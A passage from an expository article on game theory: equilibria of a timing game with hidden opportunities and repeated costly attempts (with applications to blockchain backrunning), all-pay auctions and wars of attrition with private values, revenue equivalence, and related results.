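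Since the equilibrium is symmetric, Bob uses the same successor map ψ as Ann. Suppose Ann acts at x and next at ψ(x), and Bob's last attempt before x was at w. His next attempt, at ψ(w), comes after x because w was his last attempt before x. It comes no later than ψ(x) because w is earlier than x. So Bob acts between Ann's two attempts.

If Bob hasn't acted before x, he must make his first attempt by ψ(x). To show this, it is enough to show that nobody ever starts later than ψ(c), the successor of the earliest possible attempt. Suppose Bob started later than ψ(c), or never, with probability 0.2. Ann has a best reply that includes attempts at c and ψ(c). With c = 0.1, her attempt at time 0.1 wins 10% of the time and costs 0.1, so it breaks even. If she cancelled it, her attempt at ψ(c) would still win the same prize when the prize appeared before 0.1 and Bob hadn't acted by ψ(c), which has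 probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. She would save 0.1 and lose only 0.08 in expected winnings. No change can improve on a best reply, so Bob never starts later than ψ(c).

With more players, the same calculation uses the probability that all the opponents start late, and again rules out late starts. Every opponent is therefore sure to act between any two of a player's consecutive attempts, and V(x,ψ(x)) is zero whenever there is a next attempt.

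This also explains why players who make repeated attempts never stay out. If Bob sometimes made no attempts, Ann couldn't count on him to act between hers.

No two of Ann's attempts could now win the same prize, because an opponent acts between them. Her chance of winning with the whole schedule is therefore the sum of the chances each attempt would have on its own. This is why the second attempt was so attractive in the one-attempt candidate, where each attempt won 0.368 and cost 0.1. In equilibrium, the chances still add up, but each attempt wins only as much as it costs.

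### Every attempt breaks even

Let W(x) be the chance that a single attempt at time x wins:

W(x) = ∫₀ˣ V(t,x) dt.

An attempt at time c wins whenever the prize has appeared, because no opponent has acted yet. So W(c) = c, and its expected net payoff is zero.

If Ann delays a single attempt by dx, she gains a chance dx of a new prize and loses L(0,x) dx, so W changes at the rate 1 − L(0,x). When x is the first attempt in a best reply, the condition above requires L(0,x) to equal 1 − V(x,ψ(x)). An opponent is sure to act between x and ψ(x), so V is zero and L(0,x) is 1. If x is her only attempt, the condition for a last attempt gives the same result. In both cases the gain from waiting equals the loss, so W stays at c.

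So far, the argument covers only times at which a best reply can start. But if Ann's first attempt breaks even and doesn't reduce what her later attempts earn, she can drop it and do just as well, so the shortened schedule, which starts at her second attempt, is also a best reply. By dropping one attempt after another, she can start a best reply at any time in an equilibrium schedule. These times cover the whole interval from c to 1, so W(x) = c throughout it.

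In the two-player equilibrium at c = 0.1, each player's first attempt has the density 1/x, as in the game with one attempt each, but now falls between 0.1 and 0.272. If Ann starts at 0.1, she acts again at 0.272. Bob makes exactly one attempt in between, at 0.172 on average, which is 0.1 before Ann's second attempt. Her second attempt therefore wins 10% of the time, just like her first. Her two attempts together win 20% of the time and cost 0.2, so her expected payoff is zero.

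### Why no schedule does better than nothing

A player who follows a schedule of attempts can win a prize only with the first attempt after the prize appears. That attempt would also have won if it were the only one in the schedule. The player's chance of winning is therefore at most the sum of the chances each attempt would have alone, and it is less if more than one attempt could have won the same prize alone.

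In equilibrium, each attempt from c onwards has its own chance c of winning, and an earlier attempt has a smaller chance. A schedule of k attempts therefore wins with probability at most kc. It also costs kc, so it can't make an expected profit, however the attempts are spaced. Players can't expect a loss either, since they could stay out, so each has an expected payoff of zero.

Staying out is therefore a best reply even when no player ever does it. But if one player switched to it, the others would want to play differently. If Bob stayed out of the two-player game at c = 0.1, Ann would make a single attempt at time 1 and keep 0.9.

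### A test with one attempt

The proof also gives a simple test for equilibrium when all players use the same strategy of the following form. Each player draws the time of the first attempt from a distribution without atoms and uses the same successor map ψ to set the time of each later attempt. Later attempts have later successors, and if there are repeated attempts, everyone starts between c and ψ(c). Such a profile is an equilibrium exactly when W(x) = c for every x from c to 1, meaning that a single attempt at any of these times wins with probability c.

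The test lets someone check a proposed equilibrium by considering only one attempt at a time, instead of comparing it with every possible schedule, including those with nine attempts at arbitrary times. The one-attempt candidate at c = 0.1 fails because a single attempt at 0.368 wins with probability 0.368 instead of 0.1.

The condition on single attempts isn't enough without the requirement on the form of the strategy. Suppose Ann and Bob each use a Poisson process with a rate of ten attempts per period, starting at time 0.1. From time 0.1 onwards, the average time since Bob's last attempt, counting from time 0 if he hasn't made one, is always 0.1. A single attempt by Ann at any of these times therefore wins with probability 0.1 and breaks even.

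But Ann makes nine attempts on average, not one, at a total cost of 0.9, and many of them come so close together that they could only win the same prize. The two players together win the prize 95% of the time, so each wins 0.475 on average, for a net loss of 0.425, and both would do better to stay out.

The loss comes from overlaps between a player's own attempts, so it shrinks when many players each act rarely. If 100 players use Poisson processes and any 99 of them together make ten attempts per period, a single attempt still breaks even, and the 100 players lose less than 1% of the prize in total. The Poisson guess is therefore a poor description of two players but a close approximation for many.

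### Where the proof needs symmetry

The proof relies on symmetry in several places. It rules out atoms by assuming that if Bob might act at a particular instant, Ann might too, so they risk a tie. It shows that the earliest attempts come at c by assuming that everyone's first attempts fall in the same range. Most importantly, it assumes that Bob follows the same successor map as Ann. If he followed a different one, he might not act between two of her attempts, and the chances of winning would no longer add up as the proof requires.

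Asymmetric equilibria also exist. With three players, for example, Ann and Bob can play the two-player equilibrium while Carol stays out. A single attempt by Carol would win no more often against both of them than against one, so its chance of winning is at most c. Making more attempts doesn't help her, because her total chance of winning is at most the sum of the attempts' separate chances. All three players have an expected payoff of zero. Mazorra and colleagues note that players can also sit out only some stages of the game, such as the range of times in which everyone would otherwise make a second attempt.

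Even two identical players can have an asymmetric equilibrium. Suppose an attempt costs half the prize, so that in the symmetric equilibrium each player acts with probability 0.693 and otherwise stays out. Now suppose Ann acts at time 1 whenever she would have stayed out. Her attempt at time 1 wins half the time, so it breaks even. Bob only acts before time 1, so her late attempt never takes a prize he would have won. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, and both still have an expected payoff of zero.

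Ann's strategy has an atom at time 1, which the symmetric proof rules out. Bob can't copy her, because they would then risk a tie and either would gain by acting slightly earlier. In the new equilibrium, the players make 1.69 attempts on average instead of 1.39, and somebody wins the prize 85% of the time instead of 69%.

In these examples every player's expected payoff is zero. Mazorra and colleagues expect this to hold for asymmetric equilibria in general but have not proved it, and nobody has yet described the full set of equilibria.

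### Players with different costs or values

Ann can keep a profit if her attempts become cheaper. Suppose she pays 0.4 per attempt while Bob still pays 0.5, and both continue to use the strategies from the last example. Ann always makes one attempt and wins half the time, so her expected profit is 0.1. A second attempt would add at most 0.35 to her chance of winning, which is less than the 0.4 it costs. Bob's cost and Ann's strategy haven't changed, so he still expects zero and has no better reply. The strategies therefore remain an equilibrium, and Ann's profit equals her cost advantage on one attempt.

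A similar result holds if the players value the prize differently. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and the prize is worth $12.50 to Ann and $10 to Bob. The same strategies are still an equilibrium. Ann expects to win $6.25, so her expected payoff after paying for her attempt is $1.25, while Bob's is zero.

For players with different values, Mazorra and colleagues conjecture that the outcome resembles the all-pay auction, where the strongest bidder keeps the difference between the two highest valuations. The example supports the general idea, but Ann keeps only half of the $2.50 difference. The example also applies only when attempts are so expensive that nobody makes a second one. Finding the equilibrium when attempts are cheap and players have different values remains an open problem.

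Mazorra and colleagues expect differences in players' speed to matter less while no one can see the prize. Speed could become important if every attempt missed and the players could then see the prize and race for it.

*TimeBoost and Backrunning*, a post on the research forum of the blockchain Arbitrum, studies a trader with a 200-millisecond head start who can wait to see an opportunity before acting. A slower trader, who stands for everyone else, sends attempts blindly. The post assumes that these attempts follow a Poisson process and sets the rate to maximize the slower trader's profit. In its numerical example, opportunities worth a total of 1 appear per unit of time. The fast trader keeps about 0.48, the slower one keeps 0.155, and the rest goes to fees.

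The slower trader's profit depends on treating everyone without the head start as one player. A single trader limits its attempts because extra ones would mostly win opportunities that its existing attempts already catch. Several competing traders would each gain by taking opportunities from the others, so they would make more attempts and keep less profit in total. The fast trader's profit comes from the head start, which the others can't acquire by spending more on attempts. *Blockspace Under Pressure* assumes zero profits but makes a similar exception for traders with better infrastructure or strategies.

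## How the opponents' void probabilities fix the schedule of attempts

In the symmetric equilibrium of the hidden-opportunity game, each player draws the time X of the first attempt at random and then follows the successor map ψ until the period ends. With two players and c = 0.1, for example, a player who starts at 0.165 acts again at 0.366, 0.567, 0.767 and 0.967. A player who starts at 0.223 acts again at 0.427, 0.627 and 0.827.

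If Bob knew that Ann had acted at 0.165, he could work out the times of her later attempts and act just before each one. Each of his attempts would then win about 20% of the time and cost only 10% of the prize. So the equilibrium depends on the rule that players can't see each other's attempts during the period.

Ann has no positive reason to follow ψ exactly. After an attempt at 0.165, she would lose by acting again before 0.366, because Bob might not have acted in between and her two attempts could win the same prize. Any time from 0.366 onwards gives her the same expected payoff, since by then Bob is sure to have acted and every attempt breaks even. But if Ann regularly waited longer, Bob would no longer be indifferent between his own times. ψ is like the fair coin in the dollar game, which each player uses only because it keeps the other willing to randomise.

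### What void probabilities reveal about a random set

If Ann knows the void probability V(t,y) of every interval, she can work out the payoff of any schedule. To show that the equilibrium is unique, we also need to know whether these probabilities determine Bob's strategy.

A point process is a random set of points, and it is simple if no two points coincide. A theorem of Alfréd Rényi, cited in *Clustering comparison of point processes with applications to random geometric models* (2012), states that the void probabilities of all bounded sets determine the distribution of a simple point process. These sets can have gaps, such as all times between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. *Enriched functional limit theorems for dynamical systems* (2020) uses a sharper version, attributed to Rényi and Mönch, that needs only the void probabilities of a sufficiently rich family of simple sets. On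 a time line, finite unions of intervals are enough.

*A note on the Rényi criterion for Poisson processes and their identification* (Morvai and Weiss, 2022) states Rényi's 1967 result that a process is Poisson with rate λ if every finite union of intervals with total length L is empty with probability e^(−λL) and very short intervals hardly ever contain more than one point.

The void probabilities of single intervals, however, aren't enough to fix the schedule. Suppose Bob always acts at 0.5, and tosses a coin to decide whether to act at both 0.3 and 0.7 as well. Carol also always acts at 0.5, but she uses her coin to choose one of the other two times. Every interval is as likely to be empty of Bob's attempts as of Carol's, because an interval that contains both 0.3 and 0.7 also contains 0.5. The probabilities differ only for sets that contain 0.3 and 0.7 but not 0.5, which Bob leaves empty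 half the time and Carol never does.

Matching the whole distribution of the number of points in every interval doesn't solve the problem either. Goldman's *Stochastic Point Processes* (1967) gives an example by L. Shepp. It takes a Poisson process and, only when there are exactly three points, makes their positions slightly dependent. The number of points in each interval still has a Poisson distribution, but the numbers in separate intervals are no longer independent.

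In the hidden-opportunity game, void probabilities on intervals are enough to determine the schedule of attempts because equilibrium strategies have a restricted form. Let p(t,z) be the probability that a given opponent makes no attempt between t and z. Since V(t,z) = p(t,z)^(n − 1), we can recover p from V. A player has acted by time x with probability 1 − p(0,x), which gives the distribution of first attempts.

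We can also read the successor map ψ off p. A player who acts just before x acts next just before ψ(x), so any shorter interval that starts at x may be empty, but the interval from x to ψ(x) always contains an attempt. So ψ(x) is the earliest time z at which p(x,z) reaches zero. If p doesn't reach zero by time 1, a player who acts at x makes no further attempt. Bob and Carol's strategies in the coin example don't have this form, since what either of them does after 0.5 depends on whether they acted at 0.3.

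### From one layer to the next

The single-attempt test requires an attempt at any time x from c to 1 to win with probability c. For each x, this fixes only the integral of V(t,x) over t, and many strategies can have the same integral. The Poisson process in the previous section passes the test but is not an equilibrium. If we also require the players to draw X and then follow an increasing map ψ, only one strategy passes.

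Mazorra and colleagues prove this by dividing the period into layers. The first layer runs from c₁ = c to c₂ = ψ(c₁), the second from c₂ to c₃ = ψ(c₂), and so on. Nobody starts later than ψ(c), so all first attempts fall in the first layer. Since ψ keeps attempts in order, all second attempts fall in the second layer, and so on.

For a time x in the first layer, only the opponents' first attempts matter. The test is then the same equation for F as in the game with one attempt each, which has only one solution. The layer ends when F reaches 1, because everyone has started by then.

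In the second layer, each opponent has acted once and may have acted twice. Let g be the inverse of ψ, so a player who makes a first attempt at g(x) makes a second at x. By time x, the opponents who have made a second attempt are those who made their first before g(x).

As before, if Ann delays a single attempt by dx, the chance dx of a new prize must balance the risk that an opponent acts first. The chance that a given opponent makes a second attempt during the delay is F′(g(x))g′(x) dx. That opponent's previous attempt was at g(x), so Ann loses only the chance that a prize appeared after g(x) and after the latest attempt by the other n − 2 opponents. If I(x) is the average length of this time, the gain and loss balance when

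(n − 1) F′(g(x)) g′(x) I(x) = 1.

F is already known from the first layer, and I(x) depends only on F and on values of g up to x, so the equation determines how fast g rises at each moment. We start from g(c₂) = c₁ and extend g until it reaches c₂, where the second layer ends. This gives ψ on the first layer and the distribution of second attempts, which we can use to calculate the third layer in the same way.

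Each step of the construction has only one possible result. By the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a differential equation has exactly one solution from a given starting point if its rates don't change too abruptly. Mazorra and colleagues check that this condition holds within each layer and carries over to the next. Every layer is longer than c, so the construction reaches time 1 after at most 1/c layers. The resulting strategy passes the single-attempt test, so it is an equilibrium, and it is the only symmetric one.

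A separate proof shows that an equilibrium exists without constructing one. Standard existence theorems require payoffs to change continuously with the players' times, but payoffs jump when players tie. However, a player can avoid any tie by moving their whole schedule slightly earlier, with almost no loss in payoff, so more general theorems by Reny and by Allison and Lepore apply.

### The schedule for two players

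With two players there are no other opponents, so Ann loses only the chance that a prize appeared between g(x) and x. Writing y for g(x) and ψ(y) for x turns the balance into the equation that Mazorra and colleagues give for this case:

ψ′(y) = F′(y)(ψ(y) − y).

Here F is the distribution of the attempts in the layer that contains y. In the first layer, F(y) = log(y/c). It reaches 1 at y = ec, so ψ(c) = ec, and the equation becomes ψ′(y) = ψ(y)/y − 1. The solution is

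ψ(y) = y(e − log(y/c)) for y between c and ec.

Differentiating the right-hand side gives e − log(y/c) − 1, which equals ψ(y)/y − 1, as required. At c = 0.1, a first attempt at 0.165 leads to a second at 0.165 × (2.718 − 0.5), or about 0.366. The latest possible first attempt, at ec, leads to a second at e(e − 1)c, or about 4.67c.

In later layers F changes and the formulas for ψ get longer, so it's easier to track each player's place in the order. Let s be the probability that a player starts no later than Ann did. If s is 0.5, she started at the median time. Since ψ preserves order, she has the same place in every layer. Her first attempt has index s, her second s + 1, and so on. If X(u) is the time of an attempt with index u, then ψ(X(u)) = X(u + 1).

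The density F′ at time X(u) is 1/X′(u), because F rises by du while time advances by X′(u) du. Differentiating ψ(X(u)) = X(u + 1) gives ψ′(X(u))X′(u) = X′(u + 1). If we multiply the equation for ψ by X′(u), it becomes X′(u + 1) = X(u + 1) − X(u). With the index shifted by one, this is

X′(u) = X(u) − X(u − 1), with X(0) = c and X(u) = 0 for u below 0.

The same equation covers the first layer, where it reduces to X′(u) = X(u) and gives X(u) = ce^u.

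Mazorra and colleagues don't write the equation in this form, but we can check it directly against the single-attempt test. Suppose Ann makes a single attempt at time X(u). The index of Bob's latest attempt is equally likely to be anywhere between u − 1 and u, where a negative index means that he hasn't acted yet. To win with probability c, Ann must act c later than Bob's latest attempt on average, counting from time 0 if he hasn't acted:

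X(u) − ∫ X(r) dr = c, with r running from u − 1 to u.

Differentiating this gives the equation above. At c = 0.1 and u = 2, Ann acts at 0.467 and Bob's latest attempt averages 0.367, so the difference is 0.1, as required.

### Adding up random numbers

Ćurgus and Jewett (2006), in *An unexpected limit of expected values*, studied the same equation for a different reason. Suppose we draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and add them up until the sum exceeds u. How many draws do we need on average? For u = 1 the answer is e, which was a problem in the 1958 Putnam mathematics competition. For larger u, a first draw of r leaves a distance of u − r to cover. If N(u) is the expected number of draws, then N(u) is 1 plus the average of N(u − r) over all r between 0 and 1. This is the condition for X(u) with c replaced by 1, so

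X(u) = c N(u).

We can understand the connection by tracing time backwards. From an attempt with index u, we go back to the latest attempt by an opponent. This step takes c on average and lowers the index by a uniform random amount between 0 and 1. From there, we go back to the latest attempt by a fresh opponent, and repeat until the index falls below zero, which means that nobody had acted yet and we have reached time 0. The number of steps is the number of uniform draws needed for their sum to exceed u, so the total time is c N(u) on average.

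Ćurgus and Jewett also prove that the equation has only one solution with given values for u between 0 and 1. For u between 1 and 2, N(u) is e^u − (u − 1)e^(u−1), and each later interval of length 1 adds another term. N(1) to N(4) are 2.718, 4.671, 6.667 and 8.667. Multiplying these values by c gives the ends of the layers. The table shows the ends for c = 0.1 and the schedules of Ann, who draws s = 0.5, and Bob, who draws s = 0.8.

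| Attempt | Earliest time | Latest time | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.223 |
| Second | 0.272 | 0.467 | 0.366 | 0.427 |
| Third | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.627 |
| Fourth | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.767 | 0.827 |
| Fifth | 0.867 | 1 | 0.967 | none |

The two players alternate in a fixed order, so luck in the first draw lasts for the whole period. Ann always acts shortly before Bob, so her attempts cover the long gaps since his previous ones, and she wins with probability 0.728 at a cost of 0.5. Bob, who always acts soon after her, wins with probability 0.239 at a cost of 0.4. Ann couldn't have planned this, since she didn't know Bob's starting time. Averaged over all his possible draws, she wins half the time with this schedule, which exactly covers her cost.

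### Why the attempts end up 2c apart

Ćurgus and Jewett prove that N(u) approaches 2u + 2/3 as u grows. The approximation is already close at u = 2, where it gives 4.667 and the exact value is 4.671. Raising the index by 1 therefore adds about 2c to the time, so the spacing between a player's successive attempts approaches 2c. A player who starts at the earliest possible time waits 1.72c before the second attempt, 1.95c before the third, and almost exactly 2c before each later one.

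A simpler argument gives the same spacing. If Bob acts at regular intervals of length d and Ann doesn't know when he started, the average time since his latest attempt is d/2. This average must equal c for her attempts to break even, so d is 2c.

The attempts also spread out more evenly over time. At c = 0.1, the density of attempts falls from 10 to 3.7 over the first layer, then jumps to 5.8 at the start of the second because an attempt by Bob suddenly hurts Ann less. A first attempt just before 0.272 takes any prize that has appeared since time 0, whereas a second attempt just after 0.272 takes only a prize that has appeared since his first, at about 0.1. Bob must therefore act at a higher rate to keep Ann from waiting. By the end of the third layer, the density is within 0.3% of 5, or 1/(2c).

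The number of attempts depends on the index u at time 1. There N(u) must equal 1/c, or 10, so u = 4.67. A player with s below 0.67 makes five attempts and any other player makes four, so the average is 4.67. On average, the two players together make 9.33 attempts and pay 0.933. In general, the approximation for N(u) gives an average two-player total of about 1/c − 2/3 attempts.

This even spacing assumes that the prize is equally likely to appear at any moment. If the probability that it has appeared by time t is t² instead, Ann makes an attempt whenever t², rather than t, reaches one of the times in her schedule. The number of attempts doesn't change, but they now come at 0.406, 0.605, 0.753, 0.876 and 0.983, closer together towards the end, when the prize is more likely to appear.

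Mazorra and colleagues remark that their analysis extends easily to several independent prizes. Each attempt collects every prize that has appeared since the last attempt by anyone, so the expected winnings add up. For example, five prizes worth 1 each, with the same arrival pattern and an attempt cost of 0.5, lead to the same schedule as one such prize with an attempt cost of 0.1.

### The spacing with more players

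The calculation for X(u) also works with n players. Each opponent's latest attempt lags behind Ann's index by a uniform draw between 0 and 1. Only the most recent attempt by any of them matters to Ann, and its lag is the smallest of n − 1 such draws. So X(u) is still c times an expected number of draws, but each draw is now the smallest of n − 1 uniform numbers. For three players, this gives X(u) = ce^u(sin u + cos u) in the first layer, which matches the formula derived from the equations for F.

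The smallest of n − 1 uniform numbers averages 1/n, so it takes about n such draws to raise their sum by 1. Each player's attempts should therefore be about nc apart. To see this directly, suppose every opponent acts at regular intervals of length d, with independent starting points. The time since the latest attempt by any of them then averages d/n. An attempt wins with probability c only if this average is c, so d = nc.

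Each player therefore makes fewer attempts when there are more players. At c = 0.1, a player's attempts are about 0.2 apart with one rival and about 0.3 apart with two. With ten players, the spacing would be as long as the whole period, and nobody makes a second attempt. With nine, each player can still make a second attempt, but only in the last 1% of the period.

Geneson (2016), in *Asymptotic bounds on renewal process stopping times*, extended the limit of Ćurgus and Jewett to many other kinds of random draw. For the smallest of n − 1 uniform numbers, the expected number of draws approaches nu + n/(n + 1). Setting this equal to 1/c gives the index at time 1, which is also the average number of attempts per player. Multiplying by n gives the total for all players:

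expected total number of attempts ≈ 1/c − n/(n + 1).

For two players this is 1/c − 2/3, as before, and for three it is 1/c − 3/4.

### Bounds on the total

Mazorra and colleagues call the expected total number of attempts "spam". They prove bounds on it that hold exactly at every cost, and they need neither ψ nor the approximation.

The total expected cost equals the probability that somebody wins, so it is enough to bound the probability that everyone misses the prize. By the single-attempt test, an attempt by Ann at time 1 would win with probability c, so all her opponents miss the prize with probability c. For everyone to miss it, Ann's own attempts must miss it too, which makes the probability smaller than c. Somebody therefore wins with probability above 1 − c, and the players make more than

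(1 − c)/c = 1/c − 1

attempts on average.

For the upper bound, let p(t) be the probability that a given player makes no attempt after t. The opponents all miss the prize with probability c, so the average of p(t)^(n−1) over the period is c. The probability that everyone misses it is the average of p(t)^n. With two players, these are the averages of p(t) and of its square. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so both players miss the prize with probability at least c². For n players, the corresponding inequality gives at least c^(n/(n−1)). The expected number of attempts is therefore at most

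(1 − c^(n/(n−1)))/c.

With two players and c = 0.1, the bounds are 9 and 9.9, and the actual total is 9.33. The upper bound would be exact only if p(t) were constant. But each player is certain to act again when there is plenty of time left, and p(t) rises from 0 to 1 only over roughly the last 2c of the period. The average of p(t)² is therefore 2c/3, or 0.067, well above the c² = 0.01 used in the upper bound.

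This also explains the fraction n/(n + 1) in the approximation. When each player's attempts are about nc apart, the average time from the last attempt by any player to the end of the period is nc/(n + 1), and the players miss any prize that appears in that time. With two players, Ann's own attempts reduce the chance of missing the prize from c to 2c/3.

### More players, slightly fewer attempts

Mazorra and colleagues computed the equilibrium for c = 0.05 and every number of players from 2 to 40, and found that the total number of attempts falls as the number of players rises. The total given by the approximation also falls. The table compares the approximation with their upper bound. Their lower bound is 19 in every row.

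| Players | Attempts per player | Total attempts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.67 | 19.33 | 19.95 |
| 3 | 6.42 | 19.25 | 19.78 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 19.17 | 19.53 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 19.09 | 19.28 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 19.02 | 19.07 |

Mazorra and colleagues call the fall counterintuitive and note that a blockchain operator who collects the fees could earn less when more traders compete. But the effect is small when attempts are cheap. Going from 2 players to 40 reduces the expected number of attempts by about 0.31, from 19.33, and lowers the operator's expected revenue from 0.967 to 0.951 of the prize. Even an unlimited number of players would remove only about a third of an attempt. The proportional fall is larger when attempts are expensive, as in the earlier example with c = 0.5.

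Mazorra and colleagues describe this fall differently in their paper and their post, so it is less clear what they have proved about it. In the paper, they prove only that the total is "not monotonic increasing", meaning that it can't keep rising with every added player. This follows from the bounds, since the two-player total is strictly above 1/c − 1 and the total approaches 1/c − 1 as the group grows. A large enough group must therefore make fewer attempts than two players do. They say their computations suggest that the total falls steadily.

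In the post, Mazorra and colleagues first say that the total may be non-monotone in the number of players, which would allow it to rise in places. In their list of open problems, they then say they have proved that it is non-increasing and that only a strict decrease remains to be proved. But the proposition in the paper doesn't rule out a rise when a player joins. At c = 0.05, for example, its bounds would allow 19.1 attempts with two players and 19.7 with three. Mazorra and colleagues may have confused "not increasing" with "non-increasing".

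By Geneson's limit, for any two group sizes, the larger group makes fewer attempts in total once the cost c of an attempt is small enough, because n/(n + 1) rises with n and the error in the approximation disappears as c approaches zero. How small c must be may depend on the two sizes, so this doesn't prove that the total falls with every added player at every cost.

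## Variants in which players keep part of the prize

Players expect a payoff of zero when all the strategies they use earn the same and one of them, such as quitting at once, bidding zero or staying out, earns nothing. Some changes to the rules break one of these conditions, and the players then keep part of the prize.

### Private valuations

In an exercise from the University of Edinburgh (2026), two players in an all-pay auction have private values for the prize, drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Students must show that it is an equilibrium for each player to bid half the square of their value.

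To derive this, suppose Bob's bid b(v) rises with his value v. If Ann bids b(z), she beats Bob whenever his value is below z, which has probability z. Her expected payoff is

vz − b(z),

where v is her own value. Raising z slightly, by dz, gains her v dz and costs her b′(z) dz. In a symmetric equilibrium, she must want to choose z = v, so b′(v) = v. A player with a value of zero bids nothing, which gives

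b(v) = v²/2.

Ann's payoff is then vz − z²/2, which is highest at z = v. She expects to win v² and pay v²/2, so she keeps v²/2. Her average payoff over all her possible values is 1/6.

Ann no longer randomises, because each value has one best bid. Her bid looks random to Bob only because he can't see her value. A bid of zero still earns zero, but it is a best reply only for a player with a value of zero, so the indifference principle doesn't determine what players with higher values earn.

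With n bidders, Ann wins with probability z^(n−1), and the same steps give a bid of (n − 1)vⁿ/n and a payoff of vⁿ/n. The average payoff is

1/(n(n + 1)).

When the prize is worth between zero and $10 to each bidder, two bidders keep $1.67 each on average, five keep 33 cents each, and ten keep 9 cents each. Together, n bidders keep 1/n of what the prize is worth to the winner, so competition still uses up most of the value when there are many bidders.

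### Why the war of attrition leaves the same payoffs

In a two-player war of attrition with the same private values and a waiting cost of 1 per unit of time, players with higher values plan to stay longer. Let t(v) be the planned quitting time. Suppose Ann, with value v, has reached the time at which she should be indifferent between quitting and staying slightly longer. Everyone with a lower value has already quit, so Bob's value is equally likely to be anywhere between v and 1. He quits while the planned times move from t(v) to t(v + dv) with probability dv/(1 − v), and waiting that long costs Ann t′(v) dv. The gain and the cost balance if t′(v) = v/(1 − v), so

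t(v) = log(1/(1 − v)) − v.

The table compares the two games for values between zero and $10 and a waiting cost of $1 a minute.

| Value of the prize | Chance of winning | All-pay bid | Planned quitting time | Average cost of waiting | Expected payoff in either game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20% | $0.20 | 14 s | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $5 | 50% | $1.25 | 1 min 56 s | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 90% | $4.05 | 14 min 2 s | $4.05 | $4.05 |

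A player who values the prize at $9 is willing to spend up to $14 on waiting, but usually wins much sooner, so they spend the same on average as in the all-pay auction.

To see why the payoffs agree, suppose Ann's value rises by one cent. She could go on playing as before, winning equally often at the same cost, and each win would be worth a cent more. A small rise in her value therefore increases her expected payoff by that amount times her chance of winning. In both games the player with the highest value wins, so the chances are the same, and a player with a value of zero has an expected payoff of zero. The payoffs must then be the same at every other value. Economists call this revenue equivalence, and Klemperer and Bulow used it to solve their war of attrition with many firms.

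Even if the lowest possible value is above zero, a player with that value bids zero and expects to gain nothing, because every rival is almost certain to bid more. If two players' values lie between $9 and $11, they keep 33 cents each on average, a sixth of the $2 range. If the range shrinks to two cents, from $9.99 to $10.01, they keep a third of a cent each, and their bids are spread almost evenly between zero and $10. Two players who both know that the prize is worth $10 would choose their bids at random with nearly the same distribution, but here each player's value determines their bid, as in Harsanyi's explanation of random behaviour.

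Two players with independent private values have a combined expected payoff equal to the expected difference between their values. When the values are known, the bidder with the higher value in an all-pay auction keeps the actual difference, which has the same average. Sorokin and Winter cite 2008 work by Morath and Münster in which publishing the values left the bidders' expected payoffs unchanged. The profit therefore comes from the difference between the players' values rather than from secrecy.

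Players can therefore also gain from learning more about what the prize is worth to them. If two players know only that the prize is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $10, each values it at $5 and has an expected payoff of zero. If each privately learns its exact worth to them, each player's expected payoff rises to $1.67.

Sorokin and Winter prove a similar result for conflicts that may end in disaster. In their model, two parties escalate until one concedes or a disaster strikes at a random, unseen level of escalation. The first to concede gets 1, the other gets 1 plus its benefit from prevailing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If the parties' estimates of that benefit are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the model implies that they avoid disaster 83.5% of the time. If better information spreads the estimates evenly between 0 and 1, with the same average,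 this rises to 87.3%. Parties that learn they have little to gain concede earlier, and because one concession ends the conflict, this more than offsets the persistence of the others. Each party's expected payoff also rises. Higher stakes make disaster more likely. If the estimates range from 0 to 2, the parties avoid it only 79.2% of the time.

### When one player's value hints at another's

Revenue equivalence assumes that Ann's value tells her nothing about Bob's. Krishna and Morgan (1997) dropped this assumption in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*. They let each player receive a signal about the prize and assumed that the signals are affiliated, which roughly means that a high signal for one player makes high signals for the others more likely. For example, two oil companies that survey the same field tend to get similar results.

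They found that when signals are related, but not too strongly, the war of attrition raises at least as much money from the players as the all-pay auction. The all-pay auction raises at least as much as a first-price auction, in which only the winner pays. In one of their examples, there are two players, and each player's signal is that player's own value. With values scaled to lie between zero and $10, each player keeps $1.60 on average in a second-price auction, where only the winner pays and the price is the second-highest bid. Each keeps an average of $1.57 in the all-pay auction and $1.52 in the war of attrition.

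The players keep less because a higher value for one player now makes a higher value for her rival more likely. Suppose again that Ann's value rises and she bids as before. She will then win less often. In a first-price auction she would also pay less often, but in the all-pay auction she pays the same bid. In the war of attrition she pays even more on average, because her rival is likely to stay longer. Her payoff therefore rises more slowly with her value.

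The effect can be strong enough to bring back the zero payoff. In another of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the prize is worth √(x + y) to both players, where x and y are their signals, and each player plans to stay for a time equal to half their own signal. Suppose Ann has signal x and has stayed as long as Bob would with signal y. Given the example's probabilities, Bob then quits at a rate of 1/(2√(x + y)) per unit of signal. Multiplying this rate by the value of the prize gives an expected gain of 1/2 per unit of signal. Waiting through a unit of signal takes time 1/2 and costs 1/2, so Ann breaks even at every moment. This holds whatever her signal, because a higher signal raises the value of the prize and lowers Bob's quitting rate by the same factor. Quitting at once is therefore a best reply for every player, and each has an expected payoff of zero.

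If signals are related too strongly, bids may not rise with them. Krishna and Morgan describe an example by Robert Weber in which the two signals lie either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2. If bids rose with signals, a player with a signal just below 1 would be almost sure to have the higher signal and would bid a lot, while a player with a signal just above 1 would be almost sure to lose and would bid almost nothing, which contradicts the assumption that bids rise with signals.

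### Waiting that earns money

In the war of attrition, a player who quits at once earns nothing because no one has received anything yet. The result changes if players earn income while they wait. Stańczak and Struski give the example of two shops that hold stock bought before its replacement cost went up. Both make money selling at the old price, but both will eventually have to raise it. The first to do so loses its customers to the other. The other shop may then sell more each day, but it risks running out of stock and letting its new customers down.

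In the model, each of the two players secretly commits to a date to move, no later than a deadline T. Each earns an income until they move. When one player moves, the remaining player's income stays the same or rises, but that player also incurs a penalty for being last. The penalty is fixed at that moment, so following an instant later doesn't avoid it.

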